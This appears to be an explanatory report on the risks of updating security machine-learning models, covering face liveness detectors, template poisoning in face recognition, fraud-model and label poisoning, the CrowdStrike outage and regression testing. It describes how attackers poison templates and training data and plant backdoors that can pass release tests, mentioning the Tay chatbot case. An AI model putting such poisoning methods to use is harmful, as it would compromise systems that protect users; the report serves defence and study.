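The order of the attacks made a large difference. In one test, each update added the hardest remaining attack. The detector's attack acceptance rate had fallen to 13.8% after seven updates, so a vendor that stopped testing there would have had no warning of the jump to 35.3% after the eighth. Part of that jump came from the detector accepting more faces overall, real and fake, since the false rejection rate fell by 5.5 percentage points in the same update. But the average of the two rates still rose from 16.8% to 24.9%.

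### Whose faces are in the store?

Storing even 100 images raises privacy concerns, because they are images of people. Li and colleagues write that regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, typically prohibit vendors from storing or reusing old face data without strict safeguards and explicit consent. Their abstract overstates this by saying that privacy rules "forbid" keeping past data. A vendor with a valid legal basis can keep some face images, but it must be able to find and delete them when that basis ends, for instance when a customer withdraws consent.

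A customer can agree to let the vendor train on their selfie, but the person in a stolen video used in an attack never dealt with the vendor and may not know the video exists. The vendor therefore can't ask for their consent before saving the video as a training example. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by recording volunteers, which makes retraining on stored examples look easier than it would be in a live service.

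Replay is possible without storing real faces from past datasets. *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for deepfake detection, a related problem. For each past dataset, the method stores 50 small maps of how the fakes differed from the real faces. During later training, it blends these maps into current real faces to imitate the old fakes.

They compared their method with others on two sequences of four datasets. In the first sequence, the best method that stored real faces finished with an average accuracy of 88.5% and average forgetting of 6.3 points. A method that kept only statistical summaries did better, with 90.0% and 4.1 points. In the second sequence, which introduced new types of forgery, the summary method's forgetting rose to 23.9 points, while the face-storing method's fell to 3.0. The maps worked well in both, with forgetting of 4.3 and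 2.8 points. Giving up stored faces therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but a method's success on one sequence is poor evidence that it will work on another.

The maps weren't fully anonymous either. When Zhang and colleagues ran face recognition at a setting that allows one false match in 1,000, it linked 3.9% of their replayed samples to real people in the old data, compared with 24% to 27% for two methods that stored faces.

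### Protecting the important weights

A vendor can also delete the old faces and keep a record of which weights mattered for them. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method on which SVLP-IL builds, adds a penalty to the training objective:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>new</sub>(θ) + ½ Σ *F<sub>i</sub>* (θ*<sub>i</sub>* − θ*<sub>i</sub>*\*)²

*L*<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new data, θ*<sub>i</sub>* is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*<sub>i</sub>*\* is its value at the end of the previous round. *F<sub>i</sub>* measures how sensitive the error on the old data was to that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the objective if *F<sub>i</sub>* is 200, but only 0.01 if *F<sub>i</sub>* is 2. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that mattered little for detecting the old attacks. The vendor has to calculate *F* before it deletes the old data.

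Over many updates, the penalties add up until the model can barely learn. Li and colleagues therefore penalise changes to only the half of the weights that mattered most for each past dataset. They tested different shares on a sequence of eight datasets that ended with wax figures. Protecting more weights raised the error on the wax figures. Error on the first dataset fell at first as the protected share grew, but then rose again, which they attribute to conflicting demands from the datasets in between.

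### Training small added parts

Another option is to leave the main model alone and train small modules attached to it. Cai and colleagues presented this in 2023 as the first liveness detection method that learns in sequence without stored data. They trained a base model on three large datasets, then updated it ten times, using only 50 genuine and 50 attack images each time. Each update changed only the added modules and the final decision layer.

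Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine face (50% is chance). With simple added modules, a model's score on old datasets fell by an average of 9.9 points as it learned new ones. Modules designed to pick up fine local texture reduced that drop to 3.6 points. They also raised the average score on two datasets the model never trained on from 58.7% to 78.7%.

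Cai and colleagues concluded that models which generalise better usually forget less, but their full method generalised better than elastic weight consolidation, a weight penalty, and forgot more. It lost 3.5 points on old datasets and scored 82.1% on unseen ones, compared with 0.2 points and 78.4% for the penalty. A vendor might choose the penalty if it expects familiar attacks, or accept more forgetting if it expects new ones.

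SVLP-IL combines both remedies by penalising changes to the main model and adding a small set of learned inputs, called prompts, for each dataset, plus a shared set for all of them. Since a new selfie has no dataset label, the system compares it with five stored averages per dataset and uses the prompts of the nearest match. After training on four datasets, it chose the right prompts for 97% of CASIA images but only 78% of MSU images.

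Picking the wrong prompts can raise a detector's error on old datasets, just as forgetting does. S-iPrompts, a rival method, freezes its main model and gives each dataset its own prompts, so later training can't overwrite anything. Its error on MSU still rose from 3.20% to 11.35% between the second and fourth datasets, probably because it picked the wrong prompts more often as the number of datasets grew.

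### The case for a detector that rarely needs updating

All these remedies are meant for a vendor that must keep training its detector. A detector that could recognise attacks it had never seen would avoid much of this trouble. It could stop a new attack on the first day, before anyone had labelled an example. The vendor wouldn't need to keep faces for retraining, and the detector wouldn't forget old attacks.

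Such a detector may be possible. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, suggest that many new attacks combine familiar clues in new ways. A silicone mask, for example, may combine rigid geometry, odd reflections and altered skin texture, each of which can also occur in attacks the detector already knows. Another argument is that genuine faces vary less than attacks do, so a detector could learn what genuine faces look like and reject anything too different.

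Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this second idea in *DINOFAS*. It learns a central point that represents genuine faces and scores each new face by its distance from that point. In one test, they withheld each of 14 attack types from training in turn, and the average error on the withheld type was 4.31%. The error was below 1% for seven types, including silicone masks and paper masks, but 9.88% for printed photos and 19.62% for novelty "funny eye" glasses.

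DINOFAS still learns from attacks. Training pushes known attacks away from the central point, and a separate part of the network learns to classify attacks by type. When the researchers removed this task, average error on unseen datasets rose from 9.09% to 14.03%. Much of its performance also seems to come from DINOv3, the large image model it is built on. DINOv3 with light training and an ordinary real-or-fake classifier had an average error of 10.85% and a slightly higher AUC than DINOFAS.

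In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchy nylon masks printed with faces and tested five existing detectors on this new attack without retraining them. They report each detector's equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the rates of attack acceptance and false rejection are the same. When people wore the masks over their faces, the rate ranged from 1.95% for the best detector to 17.41% for the worst. With the mask on the back of the head, it ranged from 4.43% to 28.40%.

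The best detector would have needed little or no retraining for masks worn normally. However, the researchers could find the equal error threshold only because they already had the masks, whereas an operator has to set a threshold before the attack arrives. They also filmed everything indoors on one phone model. The worst detector's results varied with its training datasets, with a standard deviation of 32 points around the 28.40% average, so a vendor can't tell from a detector's design whether it will detect a new mask.

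### Comparing the two approaches

To measure generalisation, SVLP-IL and DINOFAS were each trained on three of the four datasets from the main experiment and tested on the fourth. SVLP-IL had to train on the three datasets in sequence, while DINOFAS could train on all three together.

| Unseen dataset | SVLP-IL error (%) | DINOFAS error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSU | 6.51 | 3.75 |
| CASIA | 6.21 | 7.59 |
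| Idiap | 7.83 | 17.25 |
| OULU | 8.77 | 7.77 |
| **Average** | **7.33** | **9.09** |

Each method did better on two datasets, and DINOFAS would have the lower average if Idiap were excluded. The two teams also started from different base models and may have set their thresholds differently, so the methods are closer in performance than their averages suggest. The results show that a detector built for regular updates can generalise about as well as one designed to work without them.

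A better question for a vendor is how much an update adds. SVLP-IL had an error of 8.77% on OULU before training on it and 2.59% afterwards, a gain of 6.18 points. The same update raised its average error on the three older datasets from 0.88% to 1.93%, a loss of 1.06 points. If *w* is the share of traffic that resembles OULU, the update lowers the overall error only when:

6.18*w* > 1.06(1 − *w*), so *w* > **0.15**

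This update would do more harm than good if the new attack made up less than about 15% of traffic. The figure is approximate because it combines two experiments that may have used the older datasets in a different order. But a new attack usually starts as a tiny share of traffic, so a vendor that retrains at the first sighting could easily lose more than it gains. A single successful attack may do far more harm than a false rejection, however, which would justify updating earlier.

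### How closely laboratory sequences resemble live attacks

These sequences are tidier than real life because each dataset arrives complete and correctly labelled, and the researchers know when one ends and the next begins. The order can also be arbitrary. In the main experiment, the model learned a dataset from 2015, then two from 2012, then one from 2017. Jiang and colleagues add that tests across these older datasets mostly repeat the same printed photos and screen replays, so they reveal little about new types of attack.

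Li and colleagues cut off all access to old data, which makes their test harder in this respect than running a live service, where some attackers keep using printed photos while others try something new. A vendor that trains on recent traffic therefore gets fresh examples of common old attacks without having to store data long term. The detector is most at risk of losing the ability to detect attacks that disappear for a year and then return.

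The liveness experiments also cover only presentation attacks, not injected video. A detector that models genuine faces may accept an injected video of a stolen selfie, because the face in it is genuine. Training the detector on more such videos could teach it to reject real customers.

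## Attackers who corrupt the update: the template-poisoning experiment

In the liveness experiments, researchers chose every training example. A live service also learns from its own traffic, so its users, including hostile ones, influence its next version. Poisoning means feeding a learning system data chosen to cause errors in its next version. An attacker can target one person's stored template, a shared model's training data, or the labels on that data. The evidence for template poisoning comes only from experiments. People have attacked shared data and labels in practice, but the documented cases involve spam filters, antivirus software and a chatbot, not banks or face checks.

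### Why a stored face has to change

A template is a set of numbers, calculated from pictures of a person, that the system compares with each new picture. People age, grow beards and start wearing glasses, so a system that never updates a person's template may start to reject them. Habits can shift even faster. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports that typing speed changed significantly for 66.7% of users within 110 days.

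Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that Face ID, the iPhone's face unlock, updates its data after successful unlocks and after a near miss if the user then enters the passcode. The passcode is separate evidence that the owner is present, whereas a successful unlock shows only that the face was similar enough.

*Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) showed that an attacker could exploit such updates in a simple face-recognition system. In 2019, three Oxford researchers tested this kind of attack on modern neural networks, assuming a weaker attacker.

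### The experiment

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, simulated an attacker who presents a series of disguised faces. Each face is close enough to the owner's template that the system accepts and saves it, and each moves the template a little towards the attacker's own face. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without a disguise, while the owner can still log in and notices nothing.

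The attacker could stand in front of the camera and had one photo of the victim, but couldn't see the template or tamper with the camera feed. In the main version of the experiment, the attacker also knew which neural network the system used and how it updated templates. The disguise was a pair of coloured glasses that software drew onto photos. Nobody wore the glasses in front of a real camera, and the researchers didn't attack a commercial product.

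They tested three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from a public photo collection. Each template started with ten photos, and the system added every photo it accepted. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised photos. The table gives the attack success rates for FaceNet, with rejected attempts included in the number of attempts.

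| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored photos | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The average, with recent photos counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| The closest stored photo | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| The closest, with recent photos counting more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

Averaging dilutes each bad photo among the owner's ten, but under the closest-photo rule a single bad photo can be enough for the attack to succeed. Giving recent photos more weight also helped the attacker, although it helps the system adapt as the owner's appearance changes.

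When the attacker had to plan the disguises on a different network from the one under attack, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. The attacker still benefited from a method for choosing each disguise that had been tuned on the target system using other people's faces.

### Detecting a template that moves in one direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence. Poisoned photos all pull the template towards the same person, whereas genuine changes should vary more. If **d**₁ and **d**₂ are the directions from the template's centre to two successive new photos, the defence calculates:

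cos θ = (**d**₁ · **d**₂) / (|**d**₁| |**d**₂|)

A value near 1 means that both photos shift the template in the same direction. The researchers compared poisoned sequences with about 1.1 million genuine updates. For FaceNet, the equal error rate was 7.7% overall and 14.3% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses, which also shift a face in a consistent direction. At the equal-error threshold, the defence caught more than 99% of attacks by the second attempt. At that stage, the system still accepted the undisguised attacker less than 6% of the time.

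That result is for a system that averages its photos. Under the closest-photo rule, 40% of attacks on FaceNet succeeded after one attempt, before there was a second photo to compare. The poisoned sequences also ran without interruption. On a real phone, the owner's unlocks would fall between the attacker's, so a defence that compares only neighbouring updates might miss the pattern. With an error rate of 7.7%, a phone that saves one new sample a day would also discard about two genuine updates a month because of false alarms.

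The success rates come from older networks, and although the code is public, there seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026 on newer ones. The experiment also kept every accepted photo forever. Face ID discards added data after a finite number of unlocks, according to Apple's 2017 description, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Releases More Information About the TrueDepth Camera and Face ID Security*. A backdoor in such a system might fade unless the attacker kept renewing it.

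Researchers still propose this design. In *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, Huang and Xiang (2026) describe a system for roadside cameras that saves up to 30 new samples of each person after successful matches. In simulated side views at 45 degrees, the system raised the share of people correctly identified from 71.2% to 94.5%. It never deletes the original enrolment sample, so the owner stays recognisable. Keeping that sample wouldn't keep an attacker out, because under the system's closest-photo rule a match with any saved sample is enough. Huang and Xiang don't consider attackers.

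### What a limit on each update costs

Suppose a template is a single number *c*, and the system accepts a new sample *x* only if it lies within a distance of 1. After each acceptance, the template moves part of the way towards the sample:

*c*<sub>new</sub> = *c* + (*x* − *c*) / *n*

No update can move the template by more than 1/*n*, so a larger *n* is a stricter limit. An attacker whose face lies at a distance of 3 from the template must move the template by 2 before the system accepts that face. The table compares two limits.

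| | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted samples the attacker needs | 20 | 100 |
| Samples needed to close half the gap after the owner grows a beard | 7 | 35 |
| Result if the owner's face drifts by 0.03 per sample | The template stays within 0.3 | The system rejects the owner at the 55th sample |

The stricter limit slows the attacker and the owner equally. In the last row, it also lets the gap pass 1, so the system rejects the owner. The system then stops learning because it learns only from samples it accepts.

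Kloft and Laskov analysed this kind of average for software that detects network intrusions in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). They compared it with a system that keeps all its data, so that each new sample counts for less than the one before. In that system, a template that starts with ten samples needs at least 64 poisoned ones to move by 2, and at least 536 to move by 4. But the system also gets steadily worse at following genuine change.

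Keeping every photo doesn't guarantee protection against the Oxford attack either. The averaging systems in that experiment did so, and under Kloft and Laskov's formula, ten poisoned photos could move a ten-photo template by at most ln 2, or 0.69. That was usually enough for the attack to succeed, presumably because the networks placed many strangers only slightly outside the acceptance limit.

Limiting the attacker's share of the samples works better. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of them and genuine samples stay centred on the original template, the average displacement levels off at:

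ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the samples moves the template by only about 0.11 on average, however long the attack lasts, because the owner's samples keep pulling it back. To move it by 2, the attacker would have to supply two thirds of all samples. This protection depends on averaging, since under the closest-photo rule the owner's samples don't cancel the attacker's.

### Poisoning a model that everyone shares

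Poisoning one template endangers one account. A fraud model's training data affect every customer, but each attacker supplies a much smaller part of them.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a thief who controls customers' online banking and makes transfers that resemble the customers' usual ones. When the detector misses a fraudulent transfer, the bank records it as genuine and trains the next model on it. The thief then tries larger amounts. The simulation combined real transfers from an Italian bank with invented frauds against 30 victims at a time, over eight weeks. A thief with limited knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and the strategy. These losses occurred even though the detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims.

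Those sums probably overstate the danger from poisoning. The simulated bank discovered fraud only through its detector, but real customers complain about missing money, which lets the bank correct the labels. Weekly and fortnightly retraining also gave similar results in most tests, which suggests that much of the theft came from evading the detector rather than poisoning it.

Outside banking, PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, copied from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes a real incident in which the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. McAfee found that somebody had submitted many equivalent samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. A vendor that trained on that feed, or used it to count attacks, would have got distorted results.

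A memorandum on data poisoning from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists prominent cases involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, web-scale datasets, a propaganda network and a study of warfarin dosing. None involves a bank's fraud model or a biometric system. Banks have little reason to publicise such attacks, so their absence from the list is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

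### False labels

The clearest real attacks on labels come from spam filtering. Spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail so that Gmail's filter would learn to let it through. Elie Bursztein of Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 (*Attacks against machine learning*, 2018), but doesn't say how far any of them succeeded.

Antivirus companies have faced the reverse problem, in which someone tries to get harmless files labelled as malicious. In 2015, former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had tricked rivals in this way. Kaspersky denied it and said that an unknown third party had manipulated it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam, according to the Reuters report carried by Entrepreneur. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* adds that Microsoft and AVG had already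 noticed a campaign to create false alarms, without naming a culprit. The attacks therefore seem to have been real, although who carried them out is disputed.

The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had run experiments to expose vendors that blindly accepted malware intelligence from rivals. A bank that automatically blocks every device on a purchased or shared list also risks acting on false data.

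Card payments produce false labels. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024, updated in 2026) estimates that around one in five disputes in 2025 involved legitimate payments, including those disputed by honest mistake. In a survey for Sift's *Q4 2025 Digital Trust Index* (2025), 16% of consumers admitted filing a false fraud claim although they were satisfied with the purchase. These customers want their money back, and neither source suggests that they are trying to change the model. Their disputes may still train it to classify ordinary purchases as fraud, which raises the false rejection rate.

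A thief wants the opposite mistake, a fraud labelled as genuine. Disputing payments can't produce that, but small thefts that nobody notices can. These mislabelled thefts would be hard to tell apart from the ordinary label errors in banks' data.

False labels can do lasting damage in systems that replay stored examples to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such a system trains on the same false label again at every later update.

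### What the defences cost in speed

A provenance check examines where a sample or label came from and what supports it. On a phone, this can mean requiring the passcode before saving a new face, which takes seconds but makes unlocking less convenient. Checking disputes takes longer. Visa and Mastercard run schemes that let shops contest false claims with evidence, but a bank that waits for the outcome gets its label even later. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) also found that relatively few financial institutions had adopted these schemes. A provenance check wouldn't stop the thief in the Italian simulation, because the transfers came from real customers' accounts.

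Quarantine keeps new data out of training until complaints or odd patterns have had time to appear, but it delays model updates. In the earlier example of a fraud with 200 payments a day, the bank's new model went live on day 42. If the bank quarantines all new data for two weeks, the model goes live on day 56, after another 2,800 fraudulent payments. The bank can avoid most of that delay by training immediately on frauds that investigators have confirmed by phone, and quarantining only unconfirmed disputes and payments it presumes to be genuine.

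Bursztein recommends limiting the share of training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. This does almost no harm on a normal day. But a real attack may start at a single shop, and the limit would then discard the most useful examples. If investigators confirm ten frauds a day there and the bank accepts only five a day from each shop, collecting 300 takes 60 days instead of 30. Attackers can also get around the limit by buying accounts on a busy black market.

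How low the limit must be depends on the model. A 1% share would barely move the running average described above, but Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in an early experiment that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless.

Testing each new model on a fixed, trusted dataset delays its release very little, because a computer can run the test in minutes or hours. Bursztein calls this a "golden dataset", which the model must classify correctly before release. The test works best against poisoning that makes the model worse in general. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a particular trigger appears, can leave the test score high. To keep the dataset current, someone also has to add new attacks and new kinds of genuine behaviour,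 and check those additions as carefully as the training data.

Bursztein also advises running the old and new models on the same traffic and comparing their decisions. Slow poisoning may change the model too little in a week to stand out, so it makes sense to include a version from several months ago. That comparison will also pick up more legitimate drift, which somebody has to distinguish from poisoning.

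Human approval is practical for a shared model released once a week, but not for template updates on millions of phones. If approval takes a day, another 200 fraudulent payments go through at the bank in the example. A reviewer who sees only good test scores will approve a backdoored model, so the day is better spent examining the cases where the new model disagrees with the old one, and the data behind those cases. If those data turn out to be poisoned, the bank needs to know when they arrived, because last week's model may have learned from them too.

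## How an update can break a working system: the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

An update can also do great damage when nobody has tampered with it. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new patterns for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call lines stopped working. *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, includes an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Microsoft put the affected machines at less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*).

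### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. New versions of the sensor, which contain code and machine-learning models, go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of patterns for the sensor to look for. At the time, it sent 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers at once. The updates resembled new rules more than retrained models, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes them as separate from the sensor's AI.

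CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released that February. The new version added detection of new attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The definition for this detection listed 21 fields that a pattern could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

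One of two patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor's list held only 20 values, so the sensor read past the end of it, at an invalid memory address. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

The update file matched its definition, which had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike fixed this by making the code supply the 21st. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) attributes the failure to the update providing 21 fields when the sensor expected 20, which makes the file sound malformed.

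Several checks missed the mismatch between the definition and the code. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. The validator, a program that checks each file before release, compared the new patterns with the definition and not with what the code supplied, so it passed them. CrowdStrike relied on that result, a stress test from March, and the success of four earlier patterns when it released the new ones. The staged release of the sensor in February hadn't exposed the mismatch either, because no early user's machine had a pattern that used the 21st field.

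CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix computers that had already crashed. At first, staff had to repair them by hand, and automated repair began three days later. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

The company now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor and again when the sensor reads a pattern, and it tests specific values in every field. It also releases patterns in stages and pauses after each stage to look for problems. Customers can take new patterns early, later or not at all. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told the hearing that customers who wait risk missing the latest threat intelligence.

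The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of named-pipe activity, so an hour's pause after the first stage of a rollout would probably have been long enough to reveal this fault. If that stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

*Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) describes "community immunity", in which an attack stopped at one customer helps to protect all the others. iProov makes the same argument for handling all its customers' face checks centrally. But a channel that can send a new defence to every customer within minutes can send a mistake just as quickly.

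### Errors that leave the system running

CrowdStrike's sensor runs on customers' computers, whereas a vendor that runs its face-check or fraud model on its own servers can undo a bad update by restoring the old version, without repairing anybody's machine. Noticing the fault is harder, because a bad model keeps returning decisions that look normal, while a crashed computer is obvious. Customers whom the model wrongly refuses may complain the same day, but label delay can hide the fraud it accepts for weeks.

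Better average accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined a negative flip as a case that the old model decided correctly and the new model decides wrongly. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way:

NFR = (number of cases where old is right and new is wrong) / (number of all cases)

Suppose a vendor runs two versions of a detector on the same million sessions. The old version makes 20,000 errors, and the new one makes 15,000, including 9,000 that the old version did not make.

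| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 971,000 | 9,000 |
| **Old version wrong** | 14,000 | 6,000 |

The new version corrects 14,000 old errors but misjudges 9,000 users or payments that the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 0.9%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides the negative flips by the new model's total errors, here 9,000 / 15,000 = 60%. The vendor could truthfully announce 25% fewer errors even though most of the new version's errors affect people who had no trouble before.

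The liveness researchers' measure of forgetting can hide errors that an update introduces. When the previous version was the best so far, forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the share of cases that the update corrected. In the example, that is 0.9% − 1.4% = −0.5%, which looks like pure improvement.

Like the half total error rate, the negative flip rate combines errors on attacks with errors on genuine users, so the vendor needs a separate figure for each. If 500 of the 9,000 flips are attacks, criminals can again use methods that the old model blocked.

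### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Negative flips occur even when the data doesn't change. Yan and colleagues trained the same type of image-recognition network twice on the same photos, changing little except the random starting point. The error rates were almost identical, at 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images were negative flips.

They reduced the flips with a method called focal distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs:

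*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + λ Σ (α + β · *c<sub>i</sub>*) · *D<sub>i</sub>*

*L*<sub>new</sub> is the ordinary training error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *D<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between the two models' outputs on example *i*. *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the old model was right about that example and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for the same distance is six times as large when the old model was right. Flips fell to 2.35%, and the error rate rose slightly to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks did better on both measures (1.70% and 25.98%), but it takes 16 times the computing for every decision.

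Focal distillation helped much less when the new model also had to learn 500 extra categories. Flips on the original categories fell only from 8.05% to between 7.07% and 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new categories leave less room between the old ones. This problem applies to a detector that names the type of attack, but not to one that answers only "real" or "attack".

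A more recent experiment, on malware, is closer to fraud detection because malware also changes to evade detectors. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors every three months on two collections of Android apps. The table shows their neural-network detector's average results on past and current malware.

| Training at each update | ELSA: newly missed | ELSA: detected | TESSERACT: newly missed | TESSERACT: detected |
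|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| New data, with focal distillation | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| All data so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

On ELSA, focal distillation removed two thirds of the flips with almost no loss in detection. On TESSERACT, for every 1,000 malicious apps, it prevented about 12 new misses at each update, but the detector missed about 36 more apps overall. A model can have few negative flips partly because it detected fewer apps to begin with. The results varied widely, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. Where a company is allowed to keep its old data, training on all of it looks like the better choice, although Ghiani and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical as the data grow.

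A vendor could get a flip rate of zero by re-releasing the old model, so a limit on flips makes sense only alongside an accuracy target. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies such a limit to systems that learn to decline unanswerable questions. It sets the threshold for declining by how many previously correct answers the system would lose. A vendor could choose a stricter liveness threshold the same way, by counting the genuine users who passed before and would now fail.

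### Templates that the new model can't read

Updating a face-matching model can make stored templates unusable, a problem that liveness detectors and most fraud models don't have. A template is a list of numbers, often 512, that a model calculates from a picture of a face. Two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers only if the same model processed both. A new model may distinguish faces better but calculate different numbers for the same face, so comparing its output with an old template can be meaningless. A vendor that switched models without replacing the stored templates could lock out every customer at once.

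The direct solution, called backfilling, is to run the new model on everyone's original photo. *FastFill* (2023) notes that the cost of backfilling often stops companies from adopting a more accurate model, and proposes recomputing the templates in an order that brings most of the benefit early. Backfilling also requires the photos, so a company that deleted them for privacy has to ask its customers to enrol again.

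Enrolling everyone again is slow and never quite complete. If a bank has two million customers and 90% respond within three months, it must either lock out the other 200,000 or keep the old model running for them. Criminals could also imitate the bank's request for a new selfie. A less disruptive option is to replace each template at the customer's next successful login, using the old model to check the face and the new one to create the template. However, if the old model accepted an impostor at that login, the new template would be made from the impostor's face.

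Backward-compatible training, introduced in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), avoids both backfilling and re-enrolment. The old model's final layer, the classifier, learned to tell apart the people in its training data. Engineers freeze that layer and train the new model so that the frozen layer can still recognise people from the new model's output. This makes the new model arrange its lists of numbers more like the old model did, so the system can compare a new selfie with an old template.

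Keeping a new model compatible with an old one tends to reduce its accuracy, because it has to preserve the way a worse model arranged its representations. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) reports that compatible models are often less accurate than models trained independently. The loss depends on the method and on the old model's quality. *MixBCT* (2023), which tested compatibility on large face datasets, found that some methods work poorly when the old model was bad at telling people apart, while others constrain the new model too strongly.

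Backward-compatible training also did little to reduce negative flips when Yan and colleagues tested it, lowering the rate only from 6.44% to 6.39%. Old templates remain usable, but some customers who used to match may now fail to match.

Engineers can also convert the stored templates. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) combines a compatible new model with a small program that upgrades old templates without the original images. This suits a company that has deleted its photos, but a conversion can't recover facial detail that the old model never recorded. *QFacePlacement* (2026) tests ways of translating between two existing face models, and *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) proposes compatible representations that need neither translation nor a special training penalty.

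### Releasing a new model in steps

Three months after the CrowdStrike failure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) published *Safe software deployment* with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC. The Australian centre mentioned the outage when it introduced the guidance (ASD's ACSC, 2024). *Safe software deployment* recommends testing, a small first release, gradual expansion and a way to reverse the update. It covers software in general, so it leaves out two steps that matter for models, which are checking results by demographic group and running the new model alongside the old one without acting on its output.

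Every step gives attackers time. In the earlier card-fraud example, a new type of fraud produced 200 payments a day while the bank tested its new model for a week. The bank might divide that week as follows.

| Step | What it mainly catches | Time | Fraudulent payments meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests and group checks | Known attacks that work again; groups treated worse | 1 day | 200 |
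| Silent parallel running | Faults that appear only on live traffic | 4 days | 800 |
| Release to 1% of customers | Bad effects of the new model's decisions | 2 days | About 400 |

**Fixed regression tests** run the old and new models on a trusted dataset of the kind Bursztein recommends, and list every case the two models classify differently. Examining these cases takes most of the day. The dataset should include old attacks, even those nobody has used for years. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde" attack, in which criminals bring back old malware after an update has made the detector stop recognizing it. The dataset should also include slightly altered copies of samples, because *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that a new model can still classify a sample correctly but become more easily fooled by small changes to it.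 A fixed set of tests can pass for years without testing the part that fails, and CrowdStrike's 12 test cases had this kind of gap.

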